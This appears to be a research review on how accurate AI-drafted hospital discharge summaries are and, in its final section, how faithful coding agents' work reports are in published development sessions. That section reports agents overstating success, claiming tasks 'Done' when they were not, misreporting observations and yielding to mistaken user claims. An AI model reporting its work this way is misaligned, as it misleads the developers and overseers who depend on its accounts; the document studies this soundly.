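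The model's summaries were also much more uniform in length. They averaged 124 words and ranged from 68 to 176, whereas the physicians' averaged 204 and ranged from 40 to 966. A model that writes roughly the same amount about every patient probably leaves out the most in complicated cases.

The correctness scores and the absence of reported hallucinations are weak evidence because the reviewers had no access to the patients' charts. They could notice a statement that was implausible or conflicted with the other version, but they would have missed a plausible false one. The reviewers in San Francisco had the notes, and they found an average of almost one inaccuracy per model summary and about one hallucination for every four summaries. Mehri and colleagues argue that a reviewer without the chart is in a similar position to a family doctor who receives the summary. That is a fair description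 of how recipients use the text, but it also means they would miss the same errors.

The hospital has since let clinicians edit and use the drafts, in a pilot that Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026) describe in *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*.

### A Spanish study that favoured the model

In *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* by Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues (2026), ten primary care physicians rated 120 pairs of reports from a hospital in Granollers. GPT-4.1's reports averaged 8.14 out of 10, compared with 7.30 for those written by physicians.

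This evidence is weaker than that from the blinded studies because labels identified the model's reports and only one reviewer scored each pair. Several of the researchers work for INNEX, the company that developed the tool with the hospital, although the reviewers had no connection with the company or the hospital. Seven reviewers scored the model's reports higher on average, and three scored the physicians' higher.

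Part of the advantage may still be real. The tool filled in a template with a set place for each kind of information, and some of its largest leads over physicians were where their reports were weakest, such as family history, where it scored 1.88 out of 3 against their 1.28. It also ranked the diagnoses more clearly, and reviewers often complained about unexplained acronyms in the physicians' reports. A template may therefore prevent some of the omissions that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o made when they wrote free narratives, though no study has compared the two approaches on the same patients.

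The physicians did better on allergies (2.69 against 2.46). The model tended to use stock phrases that left it unclear whether anyone had checked for allergies. A doctor about to prescribe penicillin needs to know whether the patient said she had no allergies or the field was empty.

### A newer model, without physicians to compare

Searches found no comparisons that used a model released after 2025. The newest model with usable evidence is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote hospital courses for 25 admissions in Lin and colleagues' study. Their software learned from past summaries which chart sentences physicians tend to include. For each admission, it ranked the sentences of this kind that were missing from Gemini's text, and two clinicians judged the top ten.

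Both clinicians confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 141 omissions, an average of 5.64 per summary, but both confirmed only 71 of them, an average of 2.84. Both averages are higher than the 1.75 omissions per summary in San Francisco, but that doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse than GPT-4 Turbo. The San Francisco reviewers had to find omissions themselves, whereas software gave these clinicians a list of candidates, each with a model-written explanation. The list contained no decoys to show how readily the clinicians would call something an omission.

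Lin and colleagues did not check physicians' summaries the same way, and those might also have had many gaps. Their result shows that a 2025 model still left out things clinicians wanted, but it can't show whether such models now match physicians.

### Pending tests and follow-up tasks

A lost follow-up task can matter more than a lost detail of the hospital stay, because the hospital team may assume the recipient will do it. Searches of the medical literature and preprints found no study that counted how many pending tests, follow-up tasks or unresolved diagnoses a model left out of its summaries. The Spanish scoring sheet, for example, had 13 categories but none for pending tests or follow-up plans. In their comments, however, reviewers praised the model's follow-up recommendations and criticised physicians for leaving such advice out or making it too general.

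The closest evidence comes from a London study, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, in which resident physicians rated GPT-4's "plan and requested actions" separately from its clinical summary. In the second round of development, they rated the plan complete in 31 of 39 cases and accurate in 29. They rated the clinical summary complete in 37 of 39 and accurate in 35 of 37. In nine further cases kept back for testing, the plan was complete in seven and the clinical summary in eight, but nine cases are too few to compare the two. The study did not include physician-written summaries for comparison, but it suggests that open items are harder for a model than past events.

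One reason is that physicians rarely record finishing a task. Suppose a physician writes in Monday's ward note that a patient needs a repeat potassium test the next day, and no later note mentions it. The notes don't show whether the test took place. If the model lists it as outstanding, the family doctor may repeat it needlessly, and if the model leaves it out, the test may never be done. Physicians often don't record specialists' telephone advice either. For three of the nine test cases, the London reviewers said they would have needed to ask the team that treated the patient.

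Other studies offer only partial counts. Of the twenty Groningen summaries with the lowest completeness scores, nine lacked the management plan and two lacked follow-up or discharge advice. In the San Francisco emergency study, reviewers noted more than 60 omissions by GPT-4, but only one concerned follow-up. Half of its ten inaccuracies misreported the follow-up or the final plan, and 27 hallucinations added advice or appointments. GPT-4 was therefore more likely to invent an open item than to omit one. That may not hold for inpatients, because in the emergency study GPT-4 worked from a single short note that usually contained the plan.

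A model drafting a discharge summary may not have the plan in its input. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, split physicians' summaries of 200 intensive care admissions into 33,522 facts and found support for only 18.8% of them in the earlier notes. The unsupported facts would include decisions made on the day of discharge, such as a changed dose or a new appointment.

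The true share of missing information is probably smaller than that figure implies, because another language model checked the facts and rejected any with a meaningful detail that lacked support. It also found no support for about a third of the facts in the generated summaries, even though the models that wrote them had only the notes to work from. Missing input doesn't explain all the omissions. When the earlier notes supported a fact in the physician's summary, Llama-3.3-70B included it 33% of the time, and a medical model of the same size included it 43% of the time. Both are older open models, and a physician might have judged some of the missing facts unimportant.

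In *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025), a clinician rated summaries from several models and found that none reliably included everything in the physicians' versions. The researchers explained that follow-up instructions often appear for the first time in the discharge summary itself. One model recommended a low-residue diet that the notes never mentioned, possibly copied from an example summary in its instructions.

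Better summarising won't solve this problem by itself. A hospital could ask the discharging physician for the plan before the model writes, and could copy unfinished tests directly from the laboratory system, much as the Taiwanese nursing software marks pending cultures. Copying the tests might improve on physicians' own summaries. *Discharging Patients With Pending Microbiology Cultures* reviews a study in which more than 60% of discharging physicians were unaware of pending results. A physician's summary is therefore a poor standard for this kind of omission, because comparing it with the model's won't reveal a pending culture that both leave out.

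Rating scales can give open items more weight. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) separates missing information that would prompt the recipient to act from missing details that are only useful to know. Leaving out a specialist's request that the family doctor order a bone density scan is more serious than leaving out that the specialist has already ordered one. One serious omission limits the summary to 3 out of 5 for thoroughness, and more than one reduces the score to 1.

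Researchers could also decide which items a summary must include before anyone reads the summaries. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of newborns in intensive care, scores clinicians' and a model's summaries field by field against the full chart. It records whether each failure is an omission, an unsupported statement or a contradiction. A language model does the scoring, and such models are poor at detecting omissions. But if clinicians scored the summaries against a list that included every pending test and follow-up task, they could produce the counts that are missing.

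### Why ratings cannot show harm to patients

A side-by-side rating is good for comparing texts because both versions describe the same patient, so a difference in scores can't come from one group having been sicker. If the reviewers are blinded and have the chart, they can also count and classify the errors in each version.

The harm scores are experienced physicians' predictions of what might have happened if a clinician had relied on the summary. The researchers couldn't observe actual harm from the model's summaries because nobody used them to treat a patient. The San Francisco patients had left hospital by the end of 2022, and the researchers did their analysis in July 2024.

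Whether an error harms someone depends on events that a reviewer doesn't see. The physician may correct the draft before signing it. A laboratory may telephone the family doctor about a positive culture that the summary omitted, or the patient may bring a list of her medicines. An omission that looks mild may matter a great deal if the recipient has no other source of the information.

Even if the researchers had followed patients, the studies would have been too small to detect rare harm. If faulty summaries seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, a study of 100 patients would have about a 90% chance of including no such case. If the model doubled that risk, the chance would still be about 82%.

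Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure readmissions or medication errors, and they call for multi-hospital studies that measure them. Such a study would have to send clinicians model-drafted summaries for some patients and physician-written summaries for others, then follow both groups of patients after discharge.

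## What happens when clinicians edit and use the drafts

Hospitals usually rely on the clinician who signs a note to correct the model's draft. The unedited drafts in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* averaged almost three errors each. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a physician who checks a dictated note already knows what it should contain, which may not be true of a physician checking a summary of a week's notes.

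Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested review under time pressure at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. Epic's drafting tool, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote a hospital course for each of 100 general medicine admissions lasting four to eight days. Ten residents (physicians in specialist training) edited these drafts and the physicians' original hospital courses without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to read each chart and three minutes to edit each text so that it was complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulation. Two of a group of eight hospitalists then compared the two edited versions for each admission.

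Song and colleagues studied emergency discharge notes in Seoul. Six physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited a model's drafts for the same cases, presented in a new order. The model was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on the hospital's own machines. The researchers had trained it further on medical text and the hospital's cases. Three other emergency physicians rated the manual notes, the unedited drafts and the edited drafts without knowing how each had been produced.

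In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned physicians in a Kyoto eye department either to edit drafts or to write from scratch. Seventeen of the 21 physicians took part, and each produced a discharge summary and a referral letter for six invented patients.

The evidence from real care comes from a 24-bed ward staffed by Stanford physicians. For ten weeks from August 2025, 11 hospitalists received a new draft for each of their patients by email every morning and could use, edit or ignore it. The researchers published their results in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026, and Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) adds details of individual cases.

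| Study | Editors' knowledge of the patient | Time | Note quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and colleagues | Ten minutes with the chart | Fixed at three minutes | Edited drafts against edited physicians' texts | Confabulations compared, harm not rated |
| Song and colleagues | Had written up the same case earlier | Measured, manual notes always first | Manual, untouched and edited notes | Error audit of 50 drafts |
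| Takayama and colleagues | Invented patients | Measured in separate groups | Manual, untouched and edited notes | One rating of possible harm |
| Stanford University | Their own patients | Compared with the months before | Final notes not rated | Physicians rated drafts as they stood before editing |

### Time saved and time felt

The largest time saving was in Seoul, where the median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds by hand to 32.0 seconds with a draft. After allowing for differences between cases and physicians, Song and colleagues put the reduction at 57%. Part of that reduction probably came from practice, because every physician had read and written up all 50 patients shortly before seeing the drafts. Shuffling the cases doesn't remove that advantage. Half of the physicians would have had to start with the drafts to separate the effect of the draft from that of a second attempt.

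The Kyoto trial avoids this problem because different physicians did the editing and the writing. Editing a discharge summary took about a minute less than writing one, which took around seven and a half minutes. Editing a referral letter took 53 seconds longer than writing one, which took just under three minutes. Neither difference is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower for summaries, and from 7 seconds faster to 113 seconds slower for letters.

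Takayama and colleagues suggest that physicians had to rework the letters because the tool filled a rigid template, which suits a standard summary better than a letter to a colleague. The order of tasks may also have mattered. Everyone wrote the summary first and had already read the record by the time they reached the letter, so a draft could save them little work.

On the Stanford ward, seven physicians had usable records from before the pilot. Their median time on a discharge summary fell from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, though the difference could be due to chance. Five became faster, by up to 2.9 minutes, and two became slower, by up to 1.5 minutes. The delay between a patient's discharge and the finished summary grew by 4.3 days for one physician and did not clearly change for the other six. A longer delay matters for a handoff because a family doctor may see the patient before the summary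 arrives.

The physicians believed they were saving much more time. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, nearly a third estimated that each draft saved over 15 minutes, longer than the median summary had taken them before the pilot. The researchers think revising a draft feels like less work than composing one. The logs recorded time spent in the discharge summary, so they may also have missed time saved on reading the rest of the chart.

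Physicians' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, dropping below 1.33, the usual cutoff for clinically significant burnout according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Only ten physicians answered both surveys, though. Two of them reported more burnout after the pilot and three reported a higher mental workload, and average workload did not clearly change. The study had no comparison ward, so a quieter season or better staffing could have caused the drop. The researchers also warn that a hospital could cancel any benefit by giving physicians more patients.

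### Whether the edited notes are better

Small and colleagues measured editing by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They divided this by the length of the original or edited text, whichever was longer. By this measure, residents changed 31.5% of the text in the model's drafts and 44.8% of the text written by physicians. Small and colleagues conclude that the model's drafts were closer to the hospital's standard than the physicians' texts were.

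A low figure can also mean that the editor trusted the text too readily, and the measure gives the most weight to edits that change the most characters. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as severe when it was moderate. Correcting that word takes at most eight character changes, or 0.4% of a 2,000-character text, while deleting a harmless but wordy 300-character passage counts as 15%. In New York, the average number of character changes did not differ clearly between the model's drafts (617) and the physicians' texts (782). The clearest difference was in how much residents added, an average of 359 characters to the physicians' texts and 197 to the model's, perhaps because they found more missing from the physicians' texts.

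The hospitalists' ratings are more informative. On a scale from −10 (physician's version much better) to 10 (model's version much better), the edited drafts scored 3.00 for completeness and −0.98 for freedom from confabulation. There was no clear difference in conciseness, cohesion or the overall total.

The completeness result conflicts with findings from San Francisco and Groningen, where unedited drafts were less complete than physicians' summaries. Editing may explain some of the difference, and so may length. The New York drafts averaged 282 words before editing, compared with 226 for the physicians' versions, whereas the Groningen drafts were much shorter than the physicians' letters. The New York researchers had also spent six weeks refining their instructions to the model. Their definition of completeness covers how the patient presented, the treatment, and how the illness had resolved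 by discharge. It leaves out pending tests and follow-up, which other parts of a discharge summary may include. An edited hospital course could therefore score well for completeness even if it omitted the feverish patient's blood culture.

In Seoul, the raters preferred the edited drafts to the manual notes on all four criteria, but the unedited drafts scored highest on two of them.

| Mean score out of 5 | Manual note | Untouched draft | Edited draft |
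|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The physicians seem to have shortened the drafts and lost some useful content. For patients who had seen a specialist, the raters found the unedited draft more useful than the edited one. The fall in correctness is harder to explain, because review should remove errors. The fall was only 0.07, and the raters agreed less about correctness than about anything else they rated (intraclass correlation 0.39).

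Repetition may also have influenced these scores. The raters saw each untouched draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, and could have learned to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the untouched and edited drafts differed clearly only in conciseness, and the edited drafts still scored clearly higher than the manual notes only in clinical utility (4.43 against 4.17).

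The Kyoto drafts were weaker to begin with, and editing improved them far more. Discharge summaries scored 6.0 out of 10 unedited, 7.8 after editing and 6.9 when physicians wrote them from scratch. The corresponding scores for referral letters were 5.3, 8.0 and 6.8. Letters gained the most from editing, but editing the drafts took longer than writing letters from scratch. After accounting for each physician having written several notes, the analysis found that edited drafts scored clearly higher than manual writing for letters but not for summaries.

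These quality scores have weaknesses despite the random assignment. Only one ophthalmologist rated all versions of each case, so we can't tell whether another would have agreed, and two of the five raters had written the invented records. The department had also developed the tool with a company. The raters guessed correctly that a discharge summary was a physician's unaided work 76% of the time.

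How much a draft helps also depends on the kind of note. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* reports ratings of unedited drafts from the Seoul hospital's system. Emergency discharge summaries scored 4.73 out of 5 for safety and 3.32 for usability. Assessments for anaesthetists to read before an operation scored 3.88 for safety and 2.58 for usability, and in 33 of 200 ratings the reviewer thought the draft would make decisions worse.

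### False statements that survive editing

The New York hospitalists compared the edited texts 200 times. They judged the physician's version freer of confabulations in 52 comparisons and the model's in 19, and saw no difference in 129. In 43 of the 52, they judged the physician's version only slightly better. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they make now. They name automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces and overlook its mistakes, as one possible cause. William Small, the first author, told Becker's Hospital Review (*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*) that busy people are especially prone to it because copying and pasting is so easy.

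The experiment doesn't isolate automation bias. The hospitalists saw only edited texts, so the results don't show how many errors each version contained before editing. If the drafts started with more errors, residents who checked both versions equally carefully would still have left more in the drafts.

The tool's design makes that plausible. GPT-3.5 summarised each note, and GPT-4 combined these into daily summaries and then into descriptions of what had changed from one day to the next. The final text came mostly from these summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. The hospitalists attributed many of the confabulations to faulty sequence or awkward wording. Newer models can read more of the original notes at once, so they don't need this method.

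The residents also did not know which texts came from a model, so they could not have trusted a text for being machine-written unless they recognised the model's style. Smooth prose may still have made them less suspicious. A direct test would be to plant the same false statement in a model's text and in a physician's, then count how often editors removed it from each.

Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, a commentary on the New York study, suggest that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's chart may not be enough to detect subtle errors. Small and colleagues also acknowledge that their limits may have inflated the number of errors that survived. Ward physicians usually, but not always, know their patients better than that. April Liang, a Stanford hospitalist and one of the researchers, found the drafts especially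 helpful for complicated patients with long stays whom she first met shortly before they went home. In one draft, she noticed an anaemia that the patient's regular doctors needed to know about. A physician who has just met a patient has the most to gain from a draft but is also poorly placed to notice its errors.

Since the study, NYU Langone has linked each fact in a draft to the note it came from. The links make false statements quicker to check, but they don't help with omissions. The Stanford drafts also had such links, and physicians still reported omissions in a quarter of the drafts they assessed.

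Song and colleagues audited the 50 drafts and traced individual errors into the edited notes. They found one hallucination, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. With only six physicians editing one error, the share who would miss such an error could be anywhere from below 1% to about 64%, even if this error was typical. Inexperience may not explain why that physician missed it. The Kyoto trial found no clear sign that junior residents benefited differently from drafts than their seniors did, though it was too small to rule out a difference.

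The order of the sessions may also have made review look more reliable than it is. By the time the six physicians saw the draft that falsely mentioned a splint, they had each read that patient's record and written their own note. A physician who reads the draft before forming a view of the case has less to compare it with.

### Omissions and the editor

The Seoul audit also found six drafts that omitted something. Song and colleagues compared each one with the six physicians' manual notes on the same patient, and 21 of these 36 notes lacked the same item. They infer that the missing items were of low importance and not critical to safety.

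The total of 21 omissions could come from very different patterns. For example, all six physicians might have left out three of the items, while only one physician left out each of the other three (3 × 6 + 3 × 1 = 21). The model would then have dropped three details that five of the six physicians thought worth recording. However the omissions were spread, 15 of the 36 notes contained the item the model dropped, even though physicians spent little more than a minute on each note.

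What physicians usually write reflects their habits and what they know, so most of them may omit an important item, such as a pending test they don't know about. To judge importance, the researchers could have asked the clinicians who receive the notes, or had reviewers rate the potential harm of each omission, as the San Francisco team did.

In their audit, Song and colleagues also don't report how often the physicians put back an item the draft had left out, which would be the most direct test of review. They checked the edited notes to see who had removed the false splint, but they compared the omissions only with the manual notes. Five of the six physicians kept closer to the draft's wording than to their own earlier notes, which gives some reason to think that gaps in a draft often remain after editing.

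### Reported harm on the Stanford ward

The Stanford tool ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote a draft from the admission note and the latest progress note, revised it using the other notes in date order, and then checked it for hallucinations. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a paper on the tool's development, reports that this sequence retained more of the important facts than a single instruction with every model tested. It also cost more.

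The tool produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 219 of the final summaries (57%). They gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm if used unedited, 11 could have caused mild harm, one was likely to cause moderate harm and none was likely to cause severe harm. For nine of the 11, the physician thought mild harm was unlikely. (Stanford University's article gives 21 for mild harm, but the ratings would then add up to 110.)

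In the moderate case, the draft recorded that a patient had changed from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral antibiotic was meant to prevent an infection related to a different condition. A family doctor reading it might assume the tablets were the rest of the treatment and stop them too early. Two independent investigators later concluded that the draft posed no risk. They may be right, but the disagreement shows how much harm ratings depend on the person giving them.

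The researchers, quoted in TechTarget, described three main kinds of omission: plans for stable long-term conditions, doubt about the diagnosis or competing diagnoses, and details that the draft mentioned with too little emphasis. An unresolved diagnosis is unfinished work, and a recipient who reads a firm diagnosis has no reason to keep looking. Many other gaps had practical causes, according to epocrates. Some events happened after the overnight draft, and some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the notes the model read. A more capable model would still miss these unless the hospital connected the laboratory system and updated the draft just before discharge.

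Omissions were also the most common problem in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which is probably the review of 147 chart summaries that Lin and colleagues cite.

The 100 drafts with feedback are not a representative sample of the 384 discharges. Physicians commented on 40% of the drafts they used (88 of 219) but only 7% of those they did not use (12 of 165). If they rejected some drafts because of serious errors, most of those errors would be missing from the figures. They may also have ignored many drafts for reasons unrelated to quality. Even in a representative sample, finding no severe case in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

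The researchers describe the omissions as "identifiable during physician review". The omissions had to be identifiable, because physicians could report only those they noticed. If both the model and the physician missed a test, the omission would not have been counted. Nobody audited the final summaries against the charts. The pilot therefore recorded how dangerous physicians thought the drafts would have been without editing, but did not measure how many errors reached recipients after editing.

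The tool stayed in routine use for another six months. Stanford switched it off in April 2026, before introducing a similar product from its records supplier. The harm ratings don't apply to that product, which may use different notes and leave out different information. François Grolleau, who led the pilot, says the team plans to develop a system for evaluating vendors' tools.

### Trials that could measure the effect of review

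In larger deployments, hospitals have mostly measured use and time. Chen and colleagues' nursing logs from Taiwan, for example, don't show which edits corrected an error.

NYU Langone planned a randomized trial to compare the quality of notes, and the time spent on them, between clinicians with and without the tool. The University of Pennsylvania's trial of drafted handoffs between hospital physicians has a similar design. Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registry entries, lists a pilot for a more ambitious trial as withdrawn. The full trial would have assigned whole groups to model-assisted or ordinary discharge summaries and checked whether the assistance improved care without worsening patients' outcomes.

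## Work reports by coding agents in real development sessions

A coding agent's work report usually reaches its reader unedited, unlike a drafted discharge summary. The evidence on how accurate these reports are in everyday use comes from session logs that developers have published.

### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Most came from SpecStory, a tool that saves an agent's chat history in files that some developers publish with their code. Another 5,785 came from a dataset of logged sessions that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. In about 60% of the sessions, developers used an agent inside a code editor such as Cursor. In the rest, they used a command-line program such as Claude Code, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks.

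GPT-5.4 read the sessions and wrote up 29,896 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, GPT-5.4 checked whether the quotations supported each write-up and rejected almost half, which left 16,118. In many of the rejected episodes, the model had flagged something the developer never complained about. Two annotators reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. They also read 30 full sessions to see how many episodes the model had missed, and rated its coverage 1.77 out of 2 on average.

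This filter probably removed some false work reports. The most common reason for rejection, at 36% of rejected episodes, was an accusation in the write-up that the agent had not done something, when the log might have omitted the action. Many chat histories leave out the agent's commands and edits, so nobody can tell from them whether an agent that claimed to have updated a file did so.

GPT-5.4 labelled 22.58% of the remaining episodes as inaccurate self-reporting, meaning the agent claimed a success that didn't happen, reported an action it didn't take, or overstated how much it had covered. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. An episode could have more than one label. In one session, a developer asked an agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts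 were in place. In the next message, the developer reported that adding an extra IP address failed because the database had no column for it.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often work reports are false. A false report counts only if the developer noticed the error and objected in the chat, so the data leaves out reports with errors that developers missed or fixed without comment.

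Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message, but a larger share of their objections involved inaccurate self-reporting. Both changes were statistically significant. The larger share does not necessarily mean that objections to inaccurate self-reporting became more frequent, because complaints about faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking part of the total.

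The mix of sessions also changed, with command-line sessions concentrated in the later months. Inaccurate self-reporting accounted for 26.66% of episodes in command-line sessions and 20.36% in editors. If both shares had stayed constant while command-line sessions grew from 10% to 70% of episodes, the combined share would still have risen from 21.0% to 24.8%. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was significant. The changing mix may therefore explain part of the overall increase, although a real increase remains possible.

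### Errors that agents admitted

SWE-chat is a dataset of coding agent sessions that records more than the chat history. Developers who install a tool called Entire.io agree to publish their prompts along with the agent's replies, commands and edits. The tool links each session to the commits (saved sets of code changes) it produced. By September 2026, the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, and about 69% of the data came from Claude Code. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code. Baumann and colleagues also found that users pushed back in 45.7% of their turns.

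Yang and colleagues used these logs to study the errors in false reports. They started with 1,221 annotations that Tang's team had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, found the quoted passages in the original transcripts and recovered the complete work reports. They kept a case only if the developer had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. This left 395 claims from 297 cases.

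An admission alone is weak evidence, because an agent may give in to a mistaken complaint. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) tested how agents responded when a user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. In two of the 14 set-ups, the agent went along with the user all six times without mentioning the contradiction. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each disputed claim with the log. They set aside 56 claims because they couldn't determine the true state of the work from the log, and two of the researchers classified the other 339 (average kappa 0.757).

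| Category | Claims | Share of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent said all changes were in place, but some of the page's controls still worked the old way |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence that no test had traced to it |
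| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent called a new release healthy on the strength of a check on the old one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fall into two categories. In 110 of the overstated success claims, agents reported that a whole task was complete when part of it was missing. In another 71, they promised that the code would work under a condition that the code didn't handle. In 56 claims from the other main group, they treated a real but limited step, such as a passing test, as proof that a feature worked.

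These shares cover only the errors that developers noticed and agents admitted. A developer who runs the program soon finds out that it doesn't work, but may never count the pending tasks. Overstated success therefore probably makes up a smaller share of all false claims than of the ones counted here.

### A merge sent to the wrong repository

One case began with a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project's code. The changes were in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository, and conflicted with the project's current code. The agent merged the two versions and ran 225 tests, which all passed. It then pushed (uploaded) the result and reported "Done."

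The developer saw that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent checked which branch the pull request used and pushed the merge again under that name, but nothing changed. It then found that it had been pushing to the project's main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork. It connected to the fork, pushed the merge there, and confirmed that the pull request now contained the merged code and had no conflicts.

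The agent had merged the code, and the tests had passed. Its only false claim was "Done", because the task was to update the pull request and the agent had not updated it. A reviewer who reran the 225 tests would have found nothing wrong. If the agent had named the repository and branch it pushed to, the developer or a successor could have compared them with the pull request and spotted the mistake.

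### A plugin tested without its program

In another case, a developer's plugin made OpenCode, itself a coding agent, hang at startup. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested it with a mock client, a small stand-in for the real program, where it started in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that it should "start normally" and assured the developer that it would not hang. The developer immediately tried the plugin in OpenCode, which hung again.

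The test result was accurate, but the test didn't involve OpenCode's own services, so it couldn't show whether the plugin would start in OpenCode. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could have reported the same work faithfully by writing, "Standalone initialization with a mock client completed in 19 ms ..."

Their version keeps the result, the condition under which the agent obtained it, and the open item. The agent could also have made its report faithful by deleting the assurance about normal startup, but a successor would then have read about a successful test and might not have realised that the real one had not yet been run. The researchers recommend this three-part structure for any claim that work is complete, but haven't tested whether it changes what recipients do.

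Passing a limited test is often weak evidence that the work is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The figure was 24.5% when the previous stage had failed.

### How common unfaithful claims are

To estimate how often reports contain unfaithful claims, Yang and colleagues chose 500 SWE-chat sessions at random, so that the sample didn't depend on developers complaining. They took one report from each session where they could, which gave them 435 usable work reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the log up to that point, and another verified the judgments. They didn't call a claim unfaithful just because the agent hadn't run a test.

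They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate is probably between about 33% and 42%.

The researchers tested FaithDetector, a tool they built to find unfaithful claims, on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. The tool's published precision and recall imply that about 480 of those claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. The reports' own precision, in the sense used for clinical notes, was therefore about 80%.

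The true rates could be higher, because some claims couldn't be checked against the log, and a report whose only doubtful claims were of this kind was counted among the 273 with no unfaithful claim. Errors also differ in how much harm they could do. A wrong count of task files may be harmless, but a false statement that a security fix is live could leave a system exposed.

SWE-chat covers only public repositories whose developers chose to publish their sessions. These developers are early adopters, and the dataset excludes companies' private code. Sessions that a developer abandoned without committing any code may have left no log, so the worst failures could be under-represented. Claude models produced 94.9% of the SWE-chat responses in Tang's sample for which the model was known, so these logs provide little evidence of how other companies' models report their work.

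The two studies are also not independent, because both use SWE-chat and the classification of admitted errors starts from Tang's annotations. Only the random sample of 435 reports doesn't depend on what developers noticed, so its 37.24% is the best available estimate for real sessions.

### The cost of a challenged claim

Yang and colleagues also measured what happened after a developer challenged a claim. They traced 286 cases from the delivery of the report to the last step that dealt with the problem.

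| Per case | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent's tool calls | 35.19 | 19 | 85.8 |
| Recorded time in minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

The mean time is more than twice the median because a minority of cases took much longer. In a typical case, the agent spent five to six minutes on the problem over three exchanges with the developer.

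The recorded time covers only the agent's responses and commands. It leaves out the gaps before the developer's next message, when they may have been reading or testing the code, so the developer could have lost much more time than was recorded. But some of the work would have been necessary anyway. If the agent had noticed its mistake with the pull request, it would still have had to push the merge to the fork.

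Developers were also less happy in these exchanges. GPT-5.6 Luna, whose labels the researchers reviewed, classed 40.28% of their messages as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of messages from other SWE-chat sessions. Excluding the first complaint in each case, the figure was still 30.71%. The false claims may not have caused all of this dissatisfaction, because the software was also still broken in many of these cases.

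### Pull request descriptions and the code they describe

Both studies count false claims, which an agent can avoid by saying less. Yang and colleagues warn that training agents only to avoid false claims would favour omission. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but in one of those places it had only prepared the code. Deleting the whole statement would remove the error but also hide the places where the tooltip did work. Searches found no study that compared work reports from real sessions with their logs to count the failed attempts, skipped checks or workarounds the reports left out.

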